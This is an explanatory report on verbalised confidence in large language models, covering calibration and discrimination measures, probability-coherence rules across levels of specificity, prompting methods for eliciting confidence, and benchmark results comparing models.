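# Verbalised confidence from large language models across levels of abstraction

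## What a stated confidence means and how levels are related

Verbalised confidence is a probability, or a word or phrase expressing certainty, that a large language model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. For example, a model asked for Albert Einstein's date of birth might answer "14 March 1879" and add "90%". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to attach phrases such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence" to its answers. To their knowledge, it was the first model whose confidence, stated in natural language, matched how often its answers were correct.

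A user can ask about the same facts at several levels. They can ask for the day of Einstein's birth or only the year, and can ask a compound question whole or in parts. The model's stated confidences should be consistent with each other because they concern the same facts. But the model usually gives them in separate replies, and nothing in that process ensures consistency.

### Three measures of confidence

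Surveys commonly sort confidence measures into probability-based, consistency-based and verbalised ones, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) does. The three are easy to confuse because each gives an answer a number between 0 and 1.

Token probability is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens at each step, which a researcher with access to them can use to work out how probable the answer's tokens were. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. The score depends heavily on the text before the answer. Across five open models and four question sets, Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text. The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced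 the answers. For P(True), a related measure used in Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), the model first proposes an answer and then evaluates the probability that the answer is true.

Sampled agreement is the share of repeated answers to one question that mean the same thing. Suppose a model answers the Einstein question twenty times, and nineteen answers give a date in 1879, including twelve that give 14 March 1879. Agreement is then 0.60 on the day and 0.95 on the year. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, sampled ten answers per question and used another language model to judge which were equivalent. They call this share the model's "conditional probability", which a reader could easily mistake for token probability.

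Treating agreement among sampled answers as confidence assumes that the spread of those answers matches the model's uncertainty about the world, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) explains. This match is not automatic, because the spread comes from random choice among tokens. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) also distinguishes high agreement from correctness, because a model can repeat the same false association across many samples.

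Verbalised confidence is ordinary output text, so anyone who can chat with a model can obtain it. It may be a number or a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers models ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The number is somewhat unstable. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), two rounds of ratings for the same question-answer pairs correlated at only 0.63. Stated confidence also appears to reflect more than token probability. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that a model's internal activations explain variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not.

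All of these scores apply to a particular answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates whether a model can answer a question at all, before it generates any tokens. If a prompt does not distinguish a model's confidence that it can answer a question from its confidence that a particular answer is right, the resulting number will be hard to interpret.

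### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the ideal as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Of all the answers given with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. This condition applies to groups of answers, so a single right or wrong answer cannot show whether 0.8 was a good number to give.

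A finite test set rarely holds enough answers at each exact confidence, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of bin − mean confidence of bin|.

A model that answers 200 questions might give 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. Matta and colleagues report a variant, the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. Here it is 0.14, so figures from the two measures are not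 interchangeable.

Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Of the 200 answers, 130 are right and 70 are wrong, which gives 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 pairs, and 4,500 are ties, so the AUROC is about 0.55. This model's confidences are close to useless for picking out errors, even though their ECE looks tolerable.

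If the model instead states 0.65, its average accuracy, for every one of the 200 answers, they all fall into one bin. That bin's accuracy is 130 out of 200, so the ECE drops to zero. The AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Matta and colleagues prove the general case, and Tian and colleagues had already noted a version of it, in which a system guesses at random on two-way questions and always reports 50%. Conversely, a model that states 0.6 for every right answer and 0.4 for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but an ECE of 0.40.

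The constant answer of 0.65 also shows that calibration depends on the choice of questions. If 70% of the answers are right on one half of the test and 60% on the other, the constant's ECE is 0.05 on each half. On a harder test, its ECE could be much higher. Calibration is therefore a property of a model together with a set of questions, and changing the level of the questions changes the set.

### Specificity and decomposition

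The level of specificity is how much detail a claim commits to. Claims about one fact form a ladder:

14 March 1879 → March 1879 → 1879 → the 1870s.

Each claim implies the next, coarser one. If Einstein was born on 14 March 1879, he was born in March 1879, in 1879 and in the 1870s. Ellinger and Groh use this birth date to illustrate how a model can be unsure of the day and month but still be consistent about the year. A simple rule-based program can work out every coarser claim from a full date, but for places it needs outside knowledge, because a city's name doesn't indicate its country.

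Other kinds of answer also have ladders. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) pairs each question with correct answers ordered from finest to coarsest. For the author of *The Golden Gate*, the ladder runs from Alistair MacLean to "a Scottish novelist" to "a novelist". The instructions for building these ladders exclude trivial answers, such as "a person", which anyone could guess without knowing the book.

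The level of decomposition is whether a confidence applies to a whole answer or to one of its parts. The question "In which country was the author of this book born?" splits into who wrote the book and where that person was born. A long text similarly splits into atomic claims, which are short standalone statements that each carry one piece of information. Decomposition replaces one question with several that can each be answered incorrectly, whereas lowering the specificity of an answer keeps the same fact but gives less detail. Both can apply to the same answer, since the author's birthplace can also be given as a city, a country or a continent.

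### The probability rules that tie levels together

A set of confidences is coherent if all of them could come from one probability distribution. P(A) is the confidence that claim A is true. This report mainly uses four rules that follow from the axioms of probability.

Monotonicity applies along a ladder:

if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

A claim cannot be more probable than a more general claim that it implies. Confidence that an event happened on 14 March 1879 should therefore not exceed confidence that it happened in 1879. The two can be equal, for instance when a model is unsure of the year but certain of the day if the year is right. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, test for a strict inequality, reasoning that the broader claim in each of their pairs covers some further real possibility.

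The rule applies to claims, but users ask questions. A model might answer "14 March 1879" when asked for the day and "1880" when asked for the year. The rule does not directly relate these answers, because the day does not fall in that year. Even so, confidence in the best answer should not fall as the question gets coarser. The most probable year is at least as probable as the year that contains the most probable day, and that year is at least as probable as the day.

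A claim and its negation exhaust the possibilities:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

A model's confidence that Einstein was born in 1879 and its confidence that he was not must sum to 1, because exactly one of the two is true. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that breaks this rule by assigning 0.5 to Donald Trump becoming president and 0.7 to someone else becoming president, a total of 1.2.

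Exclusive answers compete for the same total:

P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ) ≤ 1, if at most one of the claims can be true.

Confidences in 14 March, 15 March and 2 May 1879 may add up to less than 1, since the true date may be none of them, but not to more than 1. The rule also relates the day and year levels exactly, because the probability of 1879 is the sum of the probabilities of its 365 days.

The product rule governs decomposition:

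P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A is true. The chance that both steps come out right is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. With 0.8 for the book's author and 0.9 for the birthplace once the author is right, the two-step answer gets 0.72. Multiplying by a confidence in B that ignores A is correct only when the two are independent.

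Matta and colleagues define a correct two-step answer as one that gets both steps right, and under that definition the product rule holds exactly. A grader who looks only at the final country is more generous, since a model that names the wrong Scottish novelist still ends up in Scotland. The lucky cases need a term of their own:

P(country right) = P(author right) × P(country right | author right) + P(author wrong) × P(country right | author wrong).

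If a wrong author leads to the right country 30% of the time, the total rises from 0.72 to 0.78. A confidence of 0.78 in the final answer would then be coherent, even though it is higher than the simple product.

Matta and colleagues argue that the rules of probability apply even across separate conversations, because separate prompts give separate estimates of quantities in one shared space of possibilities. Someone who estimates the chance of rain in one conversation, and of rain and cold together in another, should not give the second a higher probability than the first. The classical argument for such rules, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is based on betting. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model that gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning an election. If it treats those figures as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for each of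 two tickets, one for each candidate, worth $1 if that candidate wins. It spends $1.20, collects at most $1, and loses money whatever happens. None of this requires a model to have beliefs in any deep sense. The rules test whether its numbers can serve as probabilities, and measured violations are common.

### Why calibration at one level does not settle the others

Suppose a model gives the day of birth of 100 famous people, states a confidence of 0.6 for each, and gets 60 right. It is calibrated on days. It must also get at least 60 years right, because a correct day includes the correct year, but it could get 65 or 95 right. If it states 0.7 for every year and gets 95 right, its ECE on years is 0.25. The model is therefore poorly calibrated on years even though it is perfectly calibrated on days and its stated confidences are coherent, with each year's confidence higher than the day's.

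Similarly, when a question is split into steps, calibration on each step does not determine how often all the steps succeed. Suppose a model names the right author for 80 of 100 books and, when the user supplies the author, the right country of birth for 80 of the 100. If it states a confidence of 0.8 for every answer, it is calibrated on both steps. Both steps could succeed for anywhere from 60 to 80 books, depending on how much the errors overlap. The product of the two confidences, 0.64, is correct only if the second step succeeds for 80% of the books whose author the model got right, which calibration over all 100 books does not guarantee.

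Calibration at two levels does not guarantee coherence between them either. Take 100 people again. The model states a confidence of 0.5 on every day of birth and gets 50 right. On the year, it states 0.4 for 50 of the people and gets 20 right, and it states 0.9 for the other 50 and gets 45 right. This is possible because 15 of the correct days can fall in the first group and 35 in the second, so neither group has more correct days than correct years. The ECE is zero at both levels, yet for the first group the model gives the exact day a higher probability (0.5) than the year that contains it (0.4).

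*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves that calibrated confidences must obey the probability rules on average and shows that they can break them on individual questions. In the example, averaging hides the contradiction because the average confidence is 0.5 on days and 0.65 on years, which is consistent with the rules. If the average were higher on days than on years, at least one level would have to be miscalibrated, and we could tell without looking up any birthdays. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that, in practice, coherence checks detect inconsistencies on single items that calibration averages away.

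Coherent confidences can still be poorly calibrated. A model that gives every person 0.90 for the day, 0.95 for the year and 0.99 for the decade is coherent across levels, even if nine in ten of its days are wrong. Saturation, the crowding of confidences near the top of the scale whether or not the answers are right, makes some coherence tests even easier to pass. Matta and colleagues observe that a model that gives 1.0 to everything satisfies the product rule, since 1.0 × 1.0 is 1.0. If asked about two rival dates, however, the same model breaks the limit on exclusive answers, because its confidences add up to more than 1. Coherence tests have the large advantage, which *JevBench* (2026) relies on, of needing no answer key, whereas calibration can only be measured on questions with known answers.

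## How to ask a model for its confidence

The way a model is asked for its confidence can considerably change the confidence it states. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, benchmarked several ways of asking across models and datasets. They found that the reliability of the scores depends strongly on how the user asks, and that certain prompts produce well-calibrated scores. The prompt writer must decide when to ask for the confidence, on what scale, whether the model should reason first, how many candidate answers it should give and how many replies to collect. If the claims are at several levels of abstraction, the writer must also decide whether to ask about them separately or together.

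Two studies from 2023 tested most of these choices on models that newer ones have long since replaced. Their figures show which choices can matter, but a current model may respond differently. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested five models on eight datasets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning, law and ethics. Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They tried every prompt on only one model, GPT-3.5, with these calibration errors:

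| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, number in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, number in a follow-up | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning, one guess, number in a follow-up | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Two guesses, numbers in the same reply | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Four guesses, numbers in the same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One guess, phrase valued by a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
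| One guess, phrase valued by past accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Their description of ECE mentions squared gaps, so it is safer to compare these figures with each other than with those of other papers.

### In the same reply or in a follow-up

Tian and colleagues asked for confidence in two ways. In the first, a single prompt asked the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess was correct, and told it to add nothing else. In the second, they asked only for the guess, then asked for the probability in a follow-up. A single prompt uses less compute and makes clear which answer the number refers to. A follow-up works for any answer, including one written by a person or another model, and it cannot affect the answer because it comes afterward.

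Asking for a confidence can affect whether the model answers at all. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt that let GPT-5 mini reply "I don't know", stated a payoff for each outcome, listed some norms of honesty and asked for a confidence. The model answered 56% of the questions in PopQA, a factual question set that includes many obscure subjects. Without the request for a confidence, it answered only 25%. They also demanded a best guess after every abstention, to see which answers the model had withheld. With the request, the share of wrong answers it withheld exceeded the share of right answers it withheld by 0.44. Without the request, the difference was 0.30, so the model abstained more often but was worse at separating wrong answers from right ones.

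For GPT-3.5 with one guess, confidence stated in the same reply as the answer was better calibrated than confidence given in a follow-up on all three question sets. Xiong and colleagues had more success with a follow-up in a new conversation, which they call self-probing. The model answers the question in one chat. In an independent chat, it then receives the question with a "possible answer", analyses that answer briefly and states how likely it is to be correct. The method is based on the observation that people often find errors more easily in someone else's work than in their own.

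Self-probing gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement over a plain request of the five prompts they compared, although no prompt was best in every case. The two studies do not establish that the new chat itself helps, because they used different questions and the self-probing prompt also includes reasoning about the answer. Asking for confidence in a separate pass also does not guarantee that it will distinguish right answers from wrong ones well. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* showed four models their own earlier answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence in each. These confidences distinguished right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did.

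### A number, a fixed list of phrases or free wording

A number from 0 to 100, or from 0 to 1, can be used directly in calculations. Models usually answer more coarsely than the scale allows, though. Xiong and colleagues mostly got multiples of five between 80 and 100. Asking for more digits, as Zong and colleagues did when they requested four decimal places, allows finer distinctions but does not ensure that they are meaningful.

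When a model picks its confidence from a fixed list of phrases, the user has to convert the phrase to a number. Tian and colleagues used a list that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They took one set of values from a survey of 123 people and another from how often the model's answers with each phrase were right on questions with known answers. For example, if 60% of the answers marked "Likely" are right, "Likely" counts as 0.6. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, the survey values made the phrases better calibrated than a single number stated by the model, and the values based on the model's accuracy did much better still.

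Much of that second improvement comes from having known answers, which also help calibrate numbers. When Tian and colleagues fitted a one-parameter rescaling to a fifth of the questions, the ECE of the single number on SciQ fell from 0.234 to 0.084. They concluded that models can express uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words.

Confidence phrases can hide incoherence between levels of abstraction. If each phrase covers a range of 0.1, a model that would give 0.88 to the day and 0.82 to the year can use the same phrase for both, so coherence tests need a finer scale.

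Free wording means asking the model something like "How sure are you, in your own words?" The replies are easy to read and can include a reason for doubt. But someone then has to turn a reply like "fairly sure, though I may be mixing up two people" into a number, and two readers may choose different numbers. This is tolerable in a conversation but a serious problem when comparing the model's confidence in a day with its confidence in a year.

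A confidence in any format is hard to trust if it changes whenever the user rewords the question. Zong and colleagues designed a test of this stability using GPT-4o mini and the 14,267 questions in PopQA. They vary the wording of the request and the confidence scale, and set the sampling temperature to 0 to limit random variation between replies. For each version, they calculate the share of wrong answers, the ECE, the correlation between confidence and token probability, and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Counting wrong answers matters because a new wording can change the answers as well as the confidences, and the ECE depends on both.

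Some changes of wording barely affect calibration. Xiong and colleagues began one prompt with "You are a confident GPT" and another with "You are a cautious GPT". The ECE was 0.274 with the first and 0.281 with the second, so telling the model to be cautious did not improve its calibration.

### With or without reasoning first

A reasoning prompt tells the model to work through the question step by step before it gives an answer and a confidence. This often improves the answers, which can make the confidences look better than they are. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Xiong and colleagues found that reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28% to 80% and cut its ECE from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. The ECE improved because accuracy rose while the confidences stayed between 80% and 100%. GPT-4 got 93.6% of the problems right and gave a confidence of 100%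 on every one, so its ECE was only 0.064 even though its confidences couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Reasoning helps calibration less where it doesn't improve the answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on business ethics fell from 67% to 61% with reasoning, and its ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.30. Tian and colleagues tried three reasoning prompts on GPT-3.5 and found that none noticeably improved calibration on their factual questions. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) chose a simple prompt that asks for one answer without reasoning, because it was competitive with more complex prompts for many combinations of model, dataset and measure.

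Newer models can write very long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) tested two versions of the small open model Qwen3-4B, one of which does this. On three multiple-choice sets, the long-reasoning version had a lower ECE for its single stated confidence than the ordinary version, which also reasoned step by step. But its AUROC was also lower on these sets, for example 0.69 against 0.76 on the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro. On HotpotQA, whose open questions require several facts, its AUROC was higher, at 0.77 against 0.64. It is sensible to let the model reason when the question calls for it, and to check discrimination separately.

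You can also ask a model for its confidence in each reasoning step, as Xiong and colleagues do with their multi-step prompt, but the overall confidence then depends on how you combine the values for each step.

### One answer or several candidates

In a top-k prompt, the user asks for the k best guesses and the probability that each is correct, then takes the guess with the highest probability. If asked for Einstein's birthday with k = 2, the model might give 14 March 1879 a probability of 0.7 and 14 April 1879 a probability of 0.2. Tian and colleagues borrowed the idea from psychology research, which found that considering alternatives makes people less overconfident.

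Asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses instead of one cut its ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.065. GPT-4 was already well calibrated on TriviaQA, and its ECE there rose from 0.024 to 0.041. Xiong and colleagues also found that top-k was the best of their prompts on GPT-3.5. Averaged over five datasets, it had an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.652, compared with 0.250 and 0.564 for the reasoning prompt. But their top-k prompt did not ask for reasoning, and GPT-3.5 solved only 23% of the arithmetic problems with it.

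Nothing in a top-k prompt stops the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two rival answers whose confidences come to 110%. Their alternative is to ask for a full probability distribution. The model reasons step by step, proposes fewer than five possible answers, always adds "None of the above", and gives confidences that must sum to 1. They compared this with a single confidence and a top-2 prompt, all three with reasoning, on three multiple-choice sets and two sets of open questions, mostly medical. The ECEs were:

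| Model and questions | Single confidence | Top-2 | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1, open | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3, open | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |

Discrimination also improved. GPT-4.1's AUROC on the multiple-choice sets rose from 0.648 with a single confidence to 0.760 with a distribution, while its accuracy barely changed. The gain was smaller for GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, whose ECE over all five sets fell from 0.154 to 0.104. For the small model, Qwen3-4B, removing the "None of the above" option raised ECE on open questions from 0.331 to 0.501, because the model then had to divide all the probability among the answers it had thought of.

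The distribution prompt uses more tokens and can make calibration worse on easy questions. GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time on MedQA, a medical exam set, and its ECE there was 0.073 with a distribution and 0.053 with a single confidence. The prompt also suits mathematics poorly, since a derivation usually leads to one result and the model has no natural alternatives to list. On a set of olympiad problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73% to 67% and its ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.305.

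### One reply or several

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found a correlation of only 0.63 between two rounds of ratings, which suggests that a single stated confidence is noisy. One can send the same prompt several times, with a temperature above 0 so that the replies vary. If the claim is the same each time, the mean of the stated confidences is the obvious summary. If the model produces a new answer each time, the answers may disagree, and that disagreement is also informative.

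Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each question five times and used the agreement among its answers as the confidence score. Average AUROC rose from 0.564 for a single stated confidence to 0.730, and on GSM8K it rose from 0.548 to 0.927. This is strong evidence for repeating the question, but the improved score does not use verbalised confidence. They also varied the replies by paraphrasing the question or adding misleading hints such as "I think the answer might be ...". On average, neither method gave as high an AUROC as repeating the question unchanged.

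Agreement and stated confidence can be combined in a weighted vote:

confidence in A = sum of the confidences in replies that give A ÷ sum of all the confidences.

Suppose three replies give 1879 with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two give 1880 with 0.6 and 0.4. Agreement on 1879 is 0.60, and the weighted vote is 2.4 ÷ 3.4, or about 0.71. A weakness of the formula is that it uses only the relative sizes of the confidences. If all five replies give 1879 with a confidence of 0.3, the weighted vote is 1, which doesn't reflect the model's stated doubt, whereas the plain mean is 0.3.

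Xiong and colleagues' other method, pair-rank, uses the order of the candidates in repeated top-k replies and ignores the numbers. It assumes that A comes before B with probability P(A) ÷ (P(A) + P(B)), then finds the probabilities, summing to 1, that make the observed orders most likely. With five replies from GPT-4 on six datasets, pair-rank had an average ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for simple agreement. The weighted vote's ranking on ECE is unclear because the paper reports an average of 0.148, but its figures for the six datasets average about 0.115. The weighted vote had the best AUROC on five of the datasets, but on arithmetic it scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

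Each extra reply takes as much compute as the first. Xiong and colleagues tried up to 13 replies and found that the improvement shrank as they added more, so a few is a reasonable start.

### Separate conversations or one prompt

Suppose the model has answered that Albert Einstein was born on "14 March 1879", and the user wants its confidence in the day, month, year and decade. To ask separately, the user opens a new conversation for each claim. In one of these, the user gives only the statement "Albert Einstein was born in 1879" and asks how likely it is to be true. To ask jointly, the user lists all four claims in one prompt and asks for a number for each.

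When there are several levels, the most important choice is whether to ask about them jointly or in separate conversations, because it determines what agreement between the numbers means. In a joint prompt, the model can see all the claims and the numbers it has already written. It can obey monotonicity by writing 80, 85, 90 and 95 without knowing anything about Einstein. In separate conversations, it has no other claim or number to adjust to. If the year still gets at least as much confidence as the day, that agreement comes from how the model rates each claim, so separate asking tests whether the model is coherent. Asking about the year in a conversation that already contains the day's number counts as joint asking.

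Asking a model to rate all its candidate answers together may still produce better-calibrated confidences. In Wang and colleagues' distribution prompt, telling the model that its confidences must sum to 1 improved calibration as well as consistency. When they removed that instruction but still had the model rate all its candidates together, GPT-4.1's ECE rose from 0.136 to 0.223 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.100 to 0.175 on open ones.

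A program that divided the unconstrained numbers by their total did slightly better than the instruction on multiple choice (0.109) and slightly worse on open questions (0.125), where it also lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.674. Distractor normalisation, a correction for separately stated confidences, also relies on comparing an answer with its rivals. All this evidence concerns rival answers at one level of abstraction, so whether a joint prompt makes a ladder of nested claims more accurate needs to be tested separately.

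Confidences for a whole ladder can also be computed from a distribution at the finest level. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to 14 March 1879, 0.1 to 15 March 1879, 0.1 to 14 March 1880 and 0.2 to "None of the above". The year 1879 then has a probability of at least 0.7, and it could be as high as 0.9 because the unlisted days may also fall in 1879. These figures are coherent because a program added them up, so they cannot test whether the model itself is coherent.

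A fair test with separate prompts requires the user to supply the claims rather than ask a new question at each level, because monotonicity applies to claims. The wording and scale should be the same at every level, or a difference between two ratings may come from the prompts. Ratings should also be repeated before a small reversal is counted as evidence. If five ratings of the claim about the day range from 0.75 to 0.90, a single rating of 0.80 for the year is weak evidence of a reversal. Four levels with five ratings each take 20 requests, whereas a joint prompt takes one.

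### A default procedure

For claims at several levels, a reasonable default is as follows:

1. Get the answer first, at the finest level of interest, and let the model reason if the question needs it. If it replies "I don't know", record that and ask for its best guess.
2. Write each claim as a full sentence. Derive the coarser claims from the answer, so that every level concerns the same answer.
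3. Open a new conversation for each claim and ask: "How likely is it that this statement is true? Reply only with a number from 0 to 100."
4. Collect about five ratings of each claim, take the mean and keep the individual numbers.
5. Check the means against the probability rules, and store them before correcting anything.
6. Try the whole procedure on a few hundred questions with known answers, then repeat it with a paraphrased request and a different scale.

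The default above differs from the advice Xiong and colleagues give practitioners, which is to use a top-k prompt, collect repeated replies, and combine them with either the weighted vote or pair-rank. They wanted the best confidence estimate for one answer, whereas the default also has to reveal contradictions between levels of abstraction. That is the main reason to use separate conversations, since there is little evidence that they improve calibration.

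A user who needs only one good number and isn't testing coherence should try a distribution prompt first, especially with a small model or hard questions. For mathematics, repeated answers are more promising. If only one call is possible, asking for the number in the same reply as the answer is a reasonable choice for short factual questions. A user who has many questions with known answers can have the model choose phrases to express its confidence, then assign each phrase its measured accuracy, provided that small differences between levels don't matter. A joint prompt makes sense when the numbers will appear side by side and must not contradict each other, but their consistency should not then count as evidence that they are right.

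## How accurate a single stated confidence is

Some current models state confidences that track their accuracy fairly well, while others give nearly the same high number to every answer. A model can also be well calibrated on one task and clearly overconfident on another. The results below concern one level of abstraction at a time, so they show how much error stated confidences contain before any comparison between levels.

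### Current frontier models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests verbalised confidence directly by asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for an answer and a probability on each of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Each of the 15 models received every question three times, with GPT-5 counted as three models because it ran at three levels of reasoning effort. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model cannot know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

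Their main measure is the Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as good confidences. For comparison, the last column below therefore gives the score a model would get by stating its average accuracy, a, as its confidence in every answer. Right answers would contribute a(1 − a)² and wrong ones (1 − a)a², which add up to a(1 − a). The values are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
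|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

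Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is right more often, and that accounts for more of its score. Claude's stated confidences score over two-fifths better than a constant confidence would, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score just over a quarter better. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored as well by stating 69% every time. The volunteer's score is hard to compare with the others because the volunteer could search the internet and had one minute per question.

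Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were not always better. The errors included underconfidence as well as overconfidence. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but they were right more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

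Results for newer models depend heavily on the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. But in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick, an older model in the same test, stated 87.5% confidence on average but was right 58.3% of the time. A small average gap is weaker evidence of good calibration than a low ECE, since overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

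On very hard problems, calibration can fail badly while some discrimination remains. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its mean estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). The ECE was 0.513, but the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved three of the eight conjectures it rated at 80–89% and only two of the 42 it rated at 50–59%. This ranking could help someone choose which conjectures to try first, though an AUROC based on nine successes is imprecise.

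All these figures are for verbalised confidence alone. ffrench-Constant and colleagues leave a comparison with token probabilities to future work, so their benchmark does not show whether another measure would have done better on the same answers.

### Compared with token probability and sampled agreement

Direct comparisons mostly use open models, whose token probabilities anyone can read. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested a small one, Llama 3.2 3B, on four question sets. They compared a single stated confidence with the probability of the answer's whole token sequence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

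| Questions | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | ECE, stated | ECE, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.646 | 0.673 | 0.183 | 0.203 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (answers from a passage) | 0.573 | 0.836 | 0.124 | 0.122 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.700 | 0.841 | 0.309 | 0.147 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.548 | 0.838 | 0.335 | 0.104 |

Token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did on every set, and by a wide margin on three. On arithmetic, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65% of its answers were right. Similarity among five sampled answers also did better than stated confidence where the researchers measured it, with an AUROC of 0.793 on trivia and 0.758 on the passages. Accuracy on trivia was 50% in the run with stated confidences and 61% in the run with token probabilities, so the two measures were not applied to the same answers and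 the comparison is imperfect.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) avoids that problem by taking both measures from the same replies. The main models got 16–29% of the ten-option questions in MMLU-Pro right. Their mean stated confidence was 60–78 points above their accuracy and 25–60 points above their mean token probability. Changing the prompt to a question about percentages did not reverse either difference for any model.

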